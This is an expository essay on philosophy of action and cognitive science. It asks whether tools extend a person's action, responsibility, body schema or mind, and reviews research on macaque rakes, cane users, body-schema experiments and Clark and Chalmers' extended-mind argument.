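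| Extended movement | Only the biological body counts | The agent | An object that counts as part of her body | Someone moves an artificial arm through a brain–machine interface |

Brey's landlord hires labourers to plant his rice. If the planting is his action at all, it is a proxy action. Jim's case could also be an extended movement, but only if the machine were part of his body. Himmelreich finds that implausible, though he mentions David Armstrong's suggestion that a person's body might be whatever she controls.

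Ruth's hammering doesn't appear in the table. She performs it herself and her biological arm moves, so it meets all three conditions. Himmelreich's argument therefore shows that people can act through tools without moving, but not that ordinary hand tools extend an action. One of his examples of extended action also seems doubtful. He imagines a pilot who programs a drone to fly a patrol and react to unexpected activity on the ground. Unlike Jim, this pilot may be asleep when the drone turns, so his part looks more like setting a mousetrap.

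### Who is responsible?

The anthropologist Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, proposes that when someone does harm with a tool, we should hold the person and the tool responsible together, rather than blaming only the person as we usually do. He describes a murder in which one man provokes the victim into chasing him into the street, and an accomplice runs the victim down with a car. Hanson agrees that the car has no responsibility by itself, because it has no choice and no awareness of consequences. But he argues that awareness and choice aren't sufficient for responsibility. Whoever is responsible must also have done the deed, and since the two men and the car did it together, he assigns responsibility to the whole they form. By the same reasoning, two people who use a rope to rescue a child from a well share the credit with the rope.

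This argument proves too much, because something can be necessary for an act without being part of the party responsible for it. The murder could not have happened without the victim either, yet the victim is not partly responsible. Hanson says we can ignore things that contribute very little, such as the make of the car, or that are always there, such as gravity, but neither exception applies to the victim.

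Hanson argues similarly that the intention to walk a tightrope belongs to the walker and the rope together, because nobody can intend to walk one if there is no possibility of a rope. Yet Ruth could intend to put up a picture tomorrow before she had bought a hammer.

Hanson gives the example of a girl whose father warns her to be careful on her bicycle, and later in his car. She eventually becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. Her responsibility has grown enormously, although she is the same person and as careful as ever. Hanson's explanation is that girl-with-bicycle, woman-with-car and president-with-trigger are three different agents. A simpler explanation is that one woman has gained the ability to do much more damage, so she has much more to be careful about. Davidson's account also allows this, since we can hold someone responsible for the distant results of her action without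 treating the action or the agent as larger.

The case for holding only the human part responsible is that a responsible agent must understand what she is doing, have reasons for it and be able to reconsider. She also needs some experience of being in control, or she could hardly tell her own decisions from things that merely happen to her. A car meets none of these conditions, so a driver and car together meet them only because the driver does. Blaming the pair would also have the strange result that, if the police crushed the car, a driver who had used it to murder someone could say the guilty party no longer existed.

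Hanson replies that we can't always separate what the person did from what the machine did, especially when the machine learns. His example is Eurotransplant, a system that uses computers to rank patients waiting for donated organs. If its software changed itself over many years, he argues, nobody could work out which part of a ranking was due to whom, and we would have to hold the whole system responsible. But not knowing whom to blame is a reason to settle in advance which people will answer for the rankings, and it doesn't make the software blameworthy.

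A harder problem arises when a device supplies the abilities that make someone responsible. In *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025) assume that a moral agent must be able to choose freely, consider what she ought to do in light of moral reasons, and act on her conclusions. They then imagine people who meet these conditions only with the help of an AI device. Mari has a severe personality disorder and can't control her impulses without a shirt that helps her. Riku often doesn't notice when he has upset someone, but a helmet can tell him. Lisa is too depressed to do what she knows she should, and a pump gives her the motivation.

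Other devices weaken their users' agency. Reko's digital assistant gradually takes over his decisions. Jari's memory aid shows him vivid images of things that never happened, and he starts to base his moral judgements on them. Sari lets a "moral enhancer" tell her what is right and loses her own motivation to do it.

Telakivi and her co-authors notice that we tend to see Mari and her shirt together as a moral agent, but Reko as a moral agent whose assistant is getting in his way. They defend this difference by starting with the abilities that make someone a moral agent and counting whatever helps to produce them as part of the agent, which includes Mari's shirt but not Reko's assistant. They also stress that whether a device is part of someone's thinking is a separate question from whether it is part of the agent.

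We can explain the same cases without treating any device as part of a person. A short-sighted driver who needs glasses to see pedestrians is to blame if she ignores them while wearing the glasses, and nobody thinks the glasses share the blame. Riku's helmet seems to work the same way. Mari's shirt and Lisa's pump go further, because they affect choice and motivation, but so do some medicines. When tablets keep a patient thinking clearly, the patient, not the tablets, is responsible for what she does. A device can therefore make someone a responsible agent without being part of that agent.

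Such a device can also make its user responsible for deciding whether to use it. Telakivi and colleagues treat that decision as a moral question in its own right. If Mari knows how she behaves without the shirt and deliberately leaves it at home, we may blame her for what follows, as we would blame the driver who set off without her glasses.

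## Does a tool become part of the user's body?

Most philosophers of action assume that Ruth's body ends at her skin, even if they think her action reaches the nail. On the stronger reading of the body claim, her body extends past her skin to include the hammer. On the weaker reading, her brain treats the hammer like a limb, or the hammer feels like one to her. Philosophers came to these ideas by describing what it is like to use a tool. Neuroscientists have since tested the weaker reading in monkeys, healthy people, and people with brain damage or artificial limbs.

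### The cane and the hammer

The psychologist William James wrote in 1890 that a surgeon seems to perceive the end of his knife directly, in a passage that Longo, Forde and colleagues (2026) quote in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*. The usual example of this is a blind person's cane, which Descartes discussed in 1637.

The French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty gave the best-known account of the cane in *Phenomenology of Perception* (1945). He claimed that a blind man used to his cane no longer perceives the cane itself but feels the kerb at its tip, without working out where the kerb is from the cane's length and the pressure on his palm. Merleau-Ponty also claimed that getting used to a hat, a car or a stick means making it part of one's body. By "body" he meant the body as a person lives and moves in it, not the body an anatomist would describe.

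In *Being and Time* (1927), Martin Heidegger describes a carpenter who, while hammering, attends to his work and not to the hammer. If the hammer breaks or turns out to be too heavy, he notices it as an object with certain properties. Heidegger's claim is about how things appear to someone using them, and he did not say that the hammer becomes part of the carpenter's body. He thought that a street also escapes the attention of the person walking on it, but the street is not part of that person's body. So a tool does not become part of the body just because its user stops noticing it.

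The American philosopher Don Ihde drew on both in *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990). In what he called an embodiment relation, a person perceives the world through a device, as she does through her glasses. He contrasted this with reading a thermometer, where she looks at the device and interprets it. Ihde thought that a device never becomes completely transparent. In one of his examples, a dentist's probe lets the dentist feel cracks too fine for a fingertip, but not the warmth or wetness of the tooth.

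These are claims about attention and experience. They could all be true even if the brain kept the tool and the body entirely separate.

### Four meanings of "embodiment"

Researchers use the word "embodiment" for several different findings, which need different tests.

| Finding | What it means | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled control | The user moves the tool, or senses with it, accurately and without much thought | Speed and accuracy |
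| Changed body schema | The brain's largely unconscious model of the body's size, shape and position has changed | Reaching with the bare hand, or pointing to touches on the arm |
| Changed peripersonal space | The space near the body, where the brain combines touch with sight or hearing, has grown or moved | Whether a distant light affects how people perceive a touch |
| Ownership | The tool feels like part of the user's own body | Questionnaires and reactions to threats |

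In their review of this research, *Tool-use*, Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2016) complain that people have confused the body schema with peripersonal space for decades. *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation*, from August 2026, also warns against confusing ownership with agency, which here means the feeling of controlling an object. A driver can feel in full control of her car without feeling that its bonnet belongs to her body.

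### Macaques with rakes

Modern research on the subject began with *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones* (1996), by the neuroscientist Atsushi Iriki and two colleagues. They trained macaques to pull in food with a rake and recorded from single neurons in a part of the brain that receives signals from both touch and sight. Some of these neurons respond both to touch on the monkey's hand and to the sight of something near it. The area where a visible object makes a neuron respond is called its visual receptive field, and for some of these neurons it moves with the hand.

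Maravita and Iriki (2004) describe the results in *Tools for the body (schema)*. The monkeys needed about two weeks of training. After they had raked in food for five minutes, the visual fields of some hand neurons grew to cover the whole length of the rake. Other neurons responded to touch around the shoulder and neck and to sights anywhere within arm's reach. Their visual fields grew to cover everything the monkey could reach with the rake. The visual fields did not change when a monkey merely held the rake. According to *The parietal lobe evolution and the emergence of material culture*, the expansion faded when the monkey went back to using its hand.

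Iriki and his colleagues suggested that these changes might reflect a new schema of the hand that included the rake. But they measured how neurons responded to things the monkey saw near the rake. Martel and colleagues therefore count the result as evidence about peripersonal space, although the original paper presented it as a change in the body schema. *From embodying tool to embodying alien limb* also treats it as only indirect evidence that the monkey's representation of its body had come to include the rake. In *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction*, a later account of the work, Iriki wrote that the changes seemed to match the monkeys' "internal states", but recordings from neurons cannot show whether the rake felt like part of the arm.

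A further experiment makes the result harder to interpret. Monkeys raked in food while watching their hands on a video screen, and the neurons' visual fields formed around the image of the hand and stretched along the image of the rake. When the experimenters hid everything on the screen except a spot at the tip of the rake, the fields formed around the spot. Maravita and Iriki think the monkeys treated the image as an extension of their own bodies, and report that an animal would pull back its real hand when a picture of a snake or spider approached the hand on the screen. But a monkey seems unlikely to treat a spot of light as part of its body, so these neurons may simply track where the monkey is acting.

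### Where does near space go?

Some of the first human evidence came from a stroke patient, P.P., who neglected one side of space, but only close to her body. When she tried to mark the middle of a nearby line, she put the mark too far to the right. With distant lines, she made this error when she used a long stick but not when she used a laser pointer. Anna Berti and Francesca Frassinetti, who studied her, concluded that the stick had made her brain treat far space as near.

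Research on blind people's canes bears more directly on Merleau-Ponty's example. Martel and colleagues describe a study in which blindfolded sighted people explored their surroundings with a cane for a few minutes. Their peripersonal space grew, but was back to normal the next day. For blind people who used a cane every day, peripersonal space reached towards the tip whenever they held the cane, and shrank to the area around the hand when they held only a handle of the same weight. Long practice therefore seems to let a person switch between a larger and a smaller peripersonal space, depending on what she is holding.

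These results do not show what shape the new space has. The psychologist Nicholas Holmes distinguished three possibilities, which Saneyoshi, Takayama and Michimata (2023) set out in *Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip*. When someone uses a long stick, the space around their hand may stretch along the whole stick (the extension hypothesis), stay where it was while a new region appears around the tip (the addition hypothesis), or move from the hand to the tip (the projection hypothesis).

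Holmes and his colleagues tested this by giving people a long tool for each hand. The participants reported where they felt a vibration on their fingers while distracting lights flashed near the handle, the middle or the tip of the tool. After they had used the tips to press distant buttons, lights near the tip and near the hand interfered with their sense of touch, but lights beside the middle of the shaft did not. This fits addition better than extension. A study of patients with brain damage who had raked objects towards themselves found changes along the whole tool, as the extension hypothesis predicts. George Park and Catherine Reed suggest that both results are right, because pressing a button requires attention only to the tip, while raking involves the whole tool.

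Saneyoshi and colleagues found evidence for projection. They had 26 students press a key as soon as they saw a target on a table, then play a hockey-like game for three minutes using a 30-centimetre stick with a small wooden cup at the end. The students did the detection task three times, with these average reaction times in milliseconds.

| Condition | Target near the hand | Target near the cup | Target far from both |
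|---|---|---|---|
| No stick, before the game | 315 | 321 | 324 |
| Holding the stick, before the game | 322 | 319 | 323 |
| Holding the stick, after the game | 304 | 297 | 306 |

At first the students were fastest near the hand. This advantage disappeared when they held the stick, and after the game they were fastest near the cup. But the differences were under ten milliseconds, and everyone did the three tasks in the same order. The game also taught them to watch the cup, so they may have been paying more attention to that part of the table.

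Holmes raised the possibility, for the whole field, that using a tool draws attention to its tip without changing peripersonal space. Martel and colleagues reply by citing an experiment in which a needle approached either people's hands or a tool they were holding. After people used the tool, their skin's response to the needle changed along the whole tool, not only at the tip. Practicing an attention task while only holding the tool had no such effect.

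Peripersonal space can also change without a tool. In *Extending peripersonal space representation without tool-use*, Serino, Canzoneri and colleagues (2015) produced such a change by repeatedly pairing a touch on the hand with a distant sound. A tool user gets much the same pairing, since she feels a tap in her hand whenever the tool's tip hits something. The change therefore seems to depend on where touch, sight and sound coincide, not on the tool itself.

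### Does the brain's arm get longer?

To test the body schema, researchers have to take the tool away and see whether the bare arm behaves differently. In *Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2009), fourteen people reached bare-handed for a block 35 centimetres away, before and after repeatedly picking it up with a 40-centimetre mechanical grabber. After they used the grabber, their hand reached a lower top speed, reached it later, and took longer to complete the movement. They opened and closed their fingers the same way as before.

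Cardinali and colleagues found almost the same pattern in another 18 people. It also appeared when people pointed at the block, although they had not practised pointing with the grabber. Another 17 people practised with a weight on the wrist as heavy as the grabber, and their movements did not change. In a separate test, 12 blindfolded people used the left hand to point to where an experimenter had touched the right arm. After using the grabber, they pointed to places further apart than before for touches on the elbow and the middle fingertip, as if the arm had become longer.

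Martel and colleagues report that people with long arms naturally reach more slowly, so slower movement is consistent with a longer arm. In The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*, Michael Arbib, who studies the brain's control of movement, suggested instead that people move less confidently, and so more slowly, just after giving up a tool. He also thought that people in the blindfold test might have pointed into an altered space, without any change in how the brain represented the arm. Cardinali replied that the participants had been good with the grabber from the start.

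The results from the group with the weights don't settle Arbib's objection, because those people never had to switch between a tool and the bare hand. Martel and colleagues describe a study that addresses it better. After using a 60-centimetre tool, people judged the middle of their forearm to be closer to the hand than they had before, as they would if the arm felt longer. People who had used a 20-centimetre tool showed no such shift, although they too had just put a tool down. The evidence for a brief change in the body schema is therefore fairly good, at least for tools that add a lot to a person's reach.

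A newer experiment, reported in *Practice-dependent changes in body representation but not in reaching distance* (Jahanian Najafabadi and Kayser, 2026), complicates this. Thirty-two people picked up virtual cubes with a virtual grabber about 75 centimetres long, practising for 30, 60, 90 or 120 trials at a time. Before and after each round, an experimenter pressed two rounded screw tips against their forearm and asked them to judge how far apart the tips were. They also judged how far they could reach with the bare arm.

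After 120 trials, people judged the gap between the tips to be 5.7 millimetres smaller on average. After the shorter rounds, the changes were between 0.6 and 2.6 millimetres, too small to rule out chance. The smaller estimates might mean that the brain's model of the forearm had grown, so that the same gap took up a smaller share of it, but Jahanian Najafabadi and Kayser acknowledge that the model could have shrunk instead. They found no significant difference when they directly compared the changes after the four amounts of practice, so it is not certain that longer practice mattered.

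After using a long virtual grabber, people estimated that they could reach 1.3 to 2.4 centimetres less far with the bare arm, although the paper's title could suggest that their estimates stayed the same. If they felt that their arms had grown, we would expect the estimates to rise. The fall was similar after 30 trials and after 120. The study had no comparison group without the virtual tool, so both changes might come from repeating the tests.

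Such conflicts are hard to resolve because researchers measure the body schema in many different ways. Zigrino, Zivi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 studies in *Body Schema plasticity of the arm* and concluded that the results are difficult to compare because the methods vary, with tasks ranging from imagining movements to marking the middle of the forearm.

### Feeling along a rod

A blind person needs to know where her cane has hit something, but the cane has no nerves. In *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools*, Miller, Fabio and colleagues (2023) tested how accurately people can locate a contact point on a tool. Thirty-eight participants held a 60-centimetre rod that they could not see, while noise in their headphones covered the sound of the blows. They struck a padded block with one of six points along the rod, then marked that point on a screen. For every 10 centimetres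 that the contact point shifted along the rod, their answers shifted by about 9.

This is possible because each point of contact on the rod produces a different pattern of vibration in the hand. Miller and colleagues think the brain then locates the touch as it would on the arm, by estimating the distance to each end (the elbow and wrist for the forearm, the handle and tip for the rod) and combining the two estimates. They call this trilateration, after a surveying method.

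The theory makes a testable prediction. Suppose the estimate from each end has a typical error of 2 centimetres, plus 0.1 centimetres for every centimetre of distance. (These numbers are only for illustration.) If the typical errors of the two estimates are σ₁ and σ₂, the best way of combining them gives an error of σ, where

σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

In the middle of the rod, both distances are 30 centimetres, so σ₁ and σ₂ are both 5 centimetres and σ is about 3.5. Ten centimetres from the handle, σ₁ is 3, σ₂ is 7 and σ is about 2.8. People should therefore be less consistent in the middle than near the ends.

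The participants' answers followed this pattern, as people's answers do for touches on the arm. The model accounted for 75% of the variation in a typical participant's errors. An alternative model, in which answers vary less near the ends only because they can't fall beyond them, accounted for 30% and fitted worse for all 38 participants. Miller and colleagues also built a simulated neural network that could locate a touch from vibrations in this way, which shows that the method can work, but not that the brain uses it.

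In *Alpha oscillations reflect similar mapping mechanisms for localizing touch on hands and tools*, Fabio, Salemme and colleagues (2024) looked for the same similarity in brain activity. They recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 20 people during taps on the hands or the tips of two rods, with the hands or rods crossed or uncrossed. The alpha rhythm, which helps the brain locate touches in the space around the body, changed in much the same way for hands and rods.

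Longo and colleagues extended this research from rods to flat objects. Twenty participants held a wooden board, 23 centimetres square, with the thumb on top and the fingers underneath. An experimenter tapped one of 36 points on the hidden board, and the participants marked the point on a picture. When the tap moved 10 centimetres across the board, from one side of the hand towards the other, their answers moved by an average of 8.4 centimetres. When it moved 10 centimetres away from the hand, their answers moved by 4.3 centimetres.

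In a second experiment, 18 people also did the task with the forearm turned by 90 degrees. Their answers were still better in the hand's side-to-side direction, even though that direction had changed relative to the room. People also perceive touches on the skin of the hand more precisely in this direction. Longo and colleagues conclude that the brain locates taps on the board by reusing its methods for locating touches on the skin. They acknowledge that the grip may have contributed. It turned with the hand, so a tap to one side would have tilted the board against the fingers in the same way in both positions.

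James and Merleau-Ponty were therefore right that people can feel things at the end of a tool, and people can also feel things along its length. But this skill does not make the rod a limb. Trilateration would work for any line with two known ends, and surveyors use it to measure fields. Miller and colleagues avoid this problem by defining embodiment as the brain's reuse of its methods for the body. On that definition their evidence is strong, but it supports only the claim that the brain locates touch on a tool in the same way as touch on the body.

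### London's litter pickers

If tools become more like hands with use, the effect should be clearest in people who have used one tool for years. *Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations of Hands and Tools* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 novices with seven experienced users of litter pickers, the long-handled grabbers for collecting rubbish. The experienced users had been picking litter for between six months and ten years, and the keenest went out for two and a half hours every day.

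Experts and novices lay in a brain scanner and watched videos, filmed from the user's viewpoint, of a hand, a litter picker or a pair of tongs picking things up. The researchers measured how much the patterns of activity differed in a visual area that responds to both hands and tools. The litter picker's pattern was further from the hand's pattern in experts than in novices, whereas it should have been closer if the experts' brains treated the litter picker as a hand. Five of the seven experts showed this greater distance when the team compared each of them with the novices. The team found a similar result in a region of the left parietal cortex that helps to control hands and tools.

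This is good evidence against the idea that practice generally makes the brain treat a tool as a hand. However, only seven experts took part, and they watched litter pickers without using them. People who look at a kind of object for years usually get better at telling it apart from others, as birdwatchers do with birds. The brain could distinguish a litter picker from a hand by sight and still adjust its model of the arm during use. A person probably needs to keep the two distinct to control both well.

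Tamar Makin, one of the team, later made a much broader argument with John Krakauer in *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023). They reject the popular idea that parts of the brain can take over entirely new jobs, for example after an amputation. They count a change as real reorganization only if an area receives a new input, performs a new kind of computation on it, and thereby affects behaviour. They think the classic cases fail this test, and that experience only strengthens or weakens abilities the brain already had.

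One example comes from mice, whose brains have a separate patch of cells for each whisker. After a stroke destroyed one patch, researchers looked for cells in neighbouring patches that had switched to responding to that patch's whisker, and found none. Some neighbouring cells had responded to that whisker all along, and their responses grew stronger when the researchers plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on it.

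The same question arises for the rake. Maravita and Iriki speculated that training might rewire the monkeys' brains and give some neurons new responses to sight and touch. Makin and Krakauer's argument suggests a more modest explanation, that the neurons already linked touch with nearby sights and kept doing so over a larger area. But their argument does not count against Miller and colleagues, who also think the brain applies an existing method to a new object.

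### Artificial limbs, extra thumbs and ownership

Prostheses are the most plausible candidates for artificial body parts, because they replace a limb and their users may wear them all day. Martel and colleagues describe a woman who moved her artificial arm in much the same way as her intact one. In another study, people who had lost part of an arm pointed too far out when asked to show where their stump ended, but only while wearing the prosthesis. These findings suggest a change in the body schema. In interviews, amputees differ in how strongly they feel that the prosthesis belongs to them, and the feeling tends to be stronger in those who use it more. In a study of wheelchair users with spinal cord injuries, most experienced the chair as part of their body and as a substitute for their legs.

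An extra robotic finger adds to the body instead of replacing a missing part. In 2021 Paulina Kieliba, Makin and their colleagues reported on people who spent five days learning to use a robotic second thumb, worn on one hand and controlled with the toes. The users became skilful with it and felt more strongly that it was part of them. Brain scans showed that the activity patterns for that hand's natural fingers had become slightly less distinct from one another, even when the users were not wearing the thumb. So an added limb may change how the brain controls the limbs a person already has.

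Evidence of ownership for ordinary tools is much weaker. Psychologists often study ownership with the rubber hand illusion. An experimenter strokes a person's hidden hand and a visible rubber hand at the same time, and many people start to feel that the rubber hand is theirs. The hidden hand may also seem closer to the rubber one than it is. Weser and Proffitt (2019), in *Tool Embodiment*, tried a version in which both hands held tools. The hidden hand seemed to shift only when the tool's action matched the hand's, as when a precise grip on chopsticks produces a precise grasp at their tips. This shift in where people feel their hand to be does not show that they feel the chopsticks are part of their body.

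### Does a useful tool need any of this?

Even if the brain treated a tool exactly like a limb, it would not follow that the tool was literally part of the body, because the brain can be wrong about what belongs to the body. A rubber hand, for instance, can feel like a real one. Martel and colleagues describe four patients who took another person's arm for their own paralysed one. After watching that arm use a tool for 15 minutes, they judged the middle of their own forearm to be closer to the hand, as healthy people do after using a long tool themselves. The other person's arm had affected their body schema without becoming part of their body. Whether an artificial leg is a body part depends partly on what we want the term to cover, for example living tissue or anything that does a limb's job, and we cannot settle that with brain scans.

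The achievement claim requires even less. A tool guided by hand requires some skilled control, but a lamp or a road requires almost none. The 20-centimetre tool did not change anyone's sense of where the middle of the forearm was, but a person can still use a short tool to pick up something too hot to touch. She can also knock down an apple with a stick without feeling that the stick belongs to her body.

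A tool can even work better when the brain does not treat it as an extension of the arm. When P.P. marked the middle of a distant line with a stick, her brain apparently treated the line as near, and she made the same mistake she made with lines close to her body. With the laser pointer, which did not have this effect, she marked the middle correctly.

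## Can a tool be part of the mind?

Some philosophers think a notebook can become part of a person's mind if she uses it in place of her memory, even though it does not feel like a limb. Their case starts from *The Extended Mind* (1998), by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, which contains one argument about the process of thinking and another about beliefs.

### Turning a shape on a screen

In the computer game Tetris, the player has to fit falling shapes into a wall at the bottom of the screen. To see whether a shape will fit, she can turn it in her imagination, or press a button and watch it turn. Clark and Chalmers cite measurements by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who found that a quarter-turn takes about 300 milliseconds with the button, including about 200 to select it, and about 1,000 in the imagination. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, rather than to put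 it in a position they have already chosen. Kirsh and Maglio call this an epistemic action, one that changes the world to make a problem easier to solve.

Clark and Chalmers then imagine a future player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. They argue roughly as follows:

1. If part of the world does something that we would readily count as part of a person's thinking if it happened in her head, then it is part of her thinking.
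2. We would count what the implant does as part of the future player's thinking.
3. When an ordinary player presses the button to see whether a shape fits, the computer does the same thing as the implant.
4. So what the computer does is part of the ordinary player's thinking.

The first premise is the parity principle. Wheeler (2011) explains in *In Search of Clarity about Parity* that we should imagine exactly the same process inside the head and then judge it without regard to where it happens. The principle does not require the computer to work like a brain.

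The second premise is weaker than it seems. Akagi (2009) observes that a stone in someone's head would not be part of her thinking, so being inside the head is not enough. *There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* adds that rotating a shape in the imagination is a conscious process, and a games console implanted in the skull would not be conscious. At most, it would give the player a conscious image, as an ordinary screen does. The argument therefore works only if some unconscious causes of mental images also count as thinking.

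### Otto and Inga

Even if the Tetris argument succeeds, a person's beliefs might still all be in her head. Clark and Chalmers's second argument is about two people who hear about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook, where he writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address in it and walks to 53rd Street too.

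Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, and most of our beliefs are like this most of the time. The argument is that Otto had one too:

1. Information counts as a person's standing belief because of how it guides her thoughts and actions, not because of where she keeps it.
2. The address in Inga's memory guides her in the way that makes it a standing belief.
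3. The address in Otto's notebook guides him in the same way.
4. So Otto believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and the entry in his notebook was part of that belief.

Clark and Chalmers point to four features of the case:

- **Constancy.** Otto always has the notebook and rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
- **Easy access.** He can get at the information without difficulty.
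- **Automatic endorsement.** He accepts what he reads without checking it.
- **Past endorsement.** He wrote the information down because he consciously accepted it at the time.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the fourth condition, past conscious acceptance, is necessary, because people may acquire ordinary beliefs without it. In *Memento's Revenge*, Clark later listed only the first three conditions. In his view, a book in someone's home library fails this test; Google on a mobile phone also fails, because people do not automatically believe what they find there.

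If the argument is right, two people can be physically identical from the skin inwards and have different beliefs. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who once wrote "51st Street" in his notebook by mistake. His brain and body are identical to Otto's, but he believes the museum is on 51st Street and goes there.

Otto cannot read his notebook in the shower, and a thief could take it. These differences between Otto and Inga matter less than they seem to, because Inga's memory can also be unavailable or damaged. She cannot recall the address when she is asleep, for example, and a surgeon could damage her memory.

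Clark thinks the most common objection is that Otto at first believes only that the address is in his notebook, and doesn't believe that the museum is on 53rd Street until he reads it. Clark replies that we could also describe Inga as believing that her memory contains the address and then consulting it. We don't, because she uses her memory without having any beliefs about it. Clark says Otto is so used to his notebook that he uses it in the same way.

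### Connected to the mind, or part of it?

Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa, two of the thesis's main critics, think it confuses coupling with constitution. Two things are coupled if they affect each other closely, but that does not make either a part of the other. For example, the nerves that make a muscle contract are coupled to it without being part of it.

In *Cognitive Spread*, Zed Adams and Chauncey Maher reply that nobody argues from coupling alone. Clark and Chalmers say that Otto's brain and notebook are both parts of a larger system, not that the notebook becomes part of his brain. In their view, the notebook belongs to that system because it does what an accepted part of the mind does.

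Adams and Maher contrast two uses of a pencil. Someone who adds 2 and 2 in her head and writes down the answer uses the pencil only to record a result. In long multiplication, the positions of the digits on the page help determine the answer, so Adams and Maher think the writing is part of the calculation.

But coupling alone does not make a mind. A bungee jumper and his cord are tightly coupled, and we cannot explain how either moves without mentioning the other, yet no thinking takes place in the cord. Adams and Maher therefore agree with Adams and Aizawa that we need a "mark of the cognitive", a feature that distinguishes thinking from everything else.

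Adams and Aizawa propose that thoughts have meaning in their own right. The words in Otto's notebook refer to a street only because English speakers use them that way, but Inga's memory does not depend on any such convention. Clark answers with the example of someone who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles, where the overlap stands for things that belong to both groups. The overlap's meaning is also a convention, but the imagined circles are clearly part of her thinking.

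This shows that not every part of a thought needs a meaning of its own. Clark admits that standing beliefs are a harder case, because until Otto reads his notebook, he has only the written words. Clark asks us to imagine Martians whose brains store images of printed words and "read" them when necessary. He thinks we would count these images as part of their memory. Vold (2015) also notes in *The Parity Argument for Extended Consciousness* that the objection would not apply if Otto relied on his partner's memory, since the partner's thoughts have meaning of their own.

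Another possible mark is that human memory follows certain psychological laws. People who learn a list remember the first and last items best, and earlier learning interferes with later learning. A list in a notebook need not show either effect. Clark replies that a general theory of storing and retrieving information might still cover both memory and notebooks, and that processes inside the head also differ greatly from one another. Wheeler thinks Clark exaggerates these differences. In his view, defenders of the thesis need a scientific account of thinking that doesn't mention where it happens, and must then check whether notebooks fit it.

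Adams and Maher suggest that a thinking system must take responsibility for what it represents, which involves criticizing itself. But when two entries in Otto's notebook conflict, Otto is the one who notices and crosses one out. He and the notebook therefore meet this requirement only because Otto could meet it without the notebook.

### The cheaper explanation

Embedded cognition is the view that people rely heavily on things around them, but that those things are not parts of their minds. Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, gives the example of a man who wants to speak to his best friend when she is the only other person in the room. He can find her by looking for something alive, without comparing everything he sees with a detailed memory of her face. The room makes his task easier, but we can explain this without treating the room as part of his mind.

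Rupert thinks embedded cognition can explain everything of this kind that extended cognition can. If so, we should prefer it, because it requires a smaller change to what we already believe. He also warns against inferring that something is part of a mind because we need to know about it to understand the mind. To understand why Germany invaded Poland in 1939, we may need to know about the German economy in the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

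Clark and Chalmers think their explanation is simpler, because mentioning the notebook whenever we explained what Otto did would add an unnecessary step. The step is unnecessary on an ordinary day, but if Otto leaves his coat on a train and panics, we have to mention the notebook in its pocket to explain why. The notebook's separateness therefore matters in just the situations where we most need to predict what he will do.

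Rupert also presents a dilemma about the four conditions. Otto can easily ring directory assistance, always does so when he needs a number, and believes whatever the operator tells him. By the first three conditions, he already has a true belief about every listed person's number, although he has never heard of most of them. The fourth condition, past endorsement, avoids this absurd result. But then a belief in the notebook depends on Otto once having consciously accepted it inside his head, which gives internal processes the special status that the thesis was supposed to deny them.

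Clark has suggested elsewhere that an outside resource must also be tailored to its user. Rupert imagines Otto as a king who orders his subjects to compile a telephone directory just for him. The directory would be tailored to Otto, but he still would not know the numbers.

### Does parity let in too much?

The philosopher Mark Sprevak turned this kind of example into an argument against functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do. Many functionalists want to allow that Martians could have beliefs even if their insides were nothing like ours, so they have to describe what a belief does in fairly general terms. Akagi reports that Sprevak concluded any description this general would imply that everyone in a library believes everything written in its books, and that a person with a graphing calculator knows integral calculus.

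Imagine a Martian that hatches with thousands of facts stored in its brain, none of which it has yet consulted. If it already believes them, the parity principle seems to imply that a reader who has just walked into a library already believes the facts in its books. Sprevak found this ridiculous and rejected functionalism because of it. We could instead deny that the Martian believes the facts yet, but we would need a reason that doesn't also rule out some of our own beliefs.

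Akagi replies that Sprevak conflates extended thinking with extended belief. A device might carry out some steps of a person's calculation without giving her any beliefs. A calculator, for instance, could be part of how she solves an equation even though she knows no calculus. This is a reasonable way to defend the Tetris argument, but it is much less helpful for defending the argument from Otto's case, which is about belief.

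*There is no Argument that the Mind Extends* objects to the parity principle itself by reversing it. Under the reversed principle, a process inside the head is not thinking if we would not count it as thinking outside the head. Most people do not regard an address in a notebook as a mental state. So, by the reversed principle, the address in Inga's memory is not one either, until she consciously recalls it.

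Both principles ignore location, but they lead to opposite conclusions. The paper argues that we can't choose between them without first deciding whether the mind can extend outside the head, so Clark and Chalmers beg the question. They partly foresaw this objection, writing that someone could consistently deny that Otto has the belief by counting only conscious beliefs, though this would be an extreme view. On that view, Inga would stop believing that she has a sister whenever she thought about something else.

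Few people would accept that, but it is not a contradiction. The parity principle gives us a reason to treat Otto and Inga alike if location is the only important difference between them. It cannot rule out other important differences, and Rupert, Adams and Aizawa argue that there are some.

### Why not consciousness?

Clark and Chalmers never claimed that conscious experience extends outside the head. Chalmers later explained that this would require two people who were the same inside but had different experiences because of what was around them. Twin Otto is an example of this for belief, but Chalmers could not construct a convincing one for experience. He suggested that consciousness may need direct access to a great deal of information per second, and that our links with the outside world are too slow. Clark agreed, comparing the body to a filter that lets through only slow signals.

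Vold doubts that speed is the issue. Computers carry out more operations per second than brains do, and light brings information to the eyes quickly enough to change what we experience from moment to moment. The parts of a system also don't all have to work at the same speed. The wheels and springs of a watch move differently, but the watch keeps time as long as each part does its job at the right moment.

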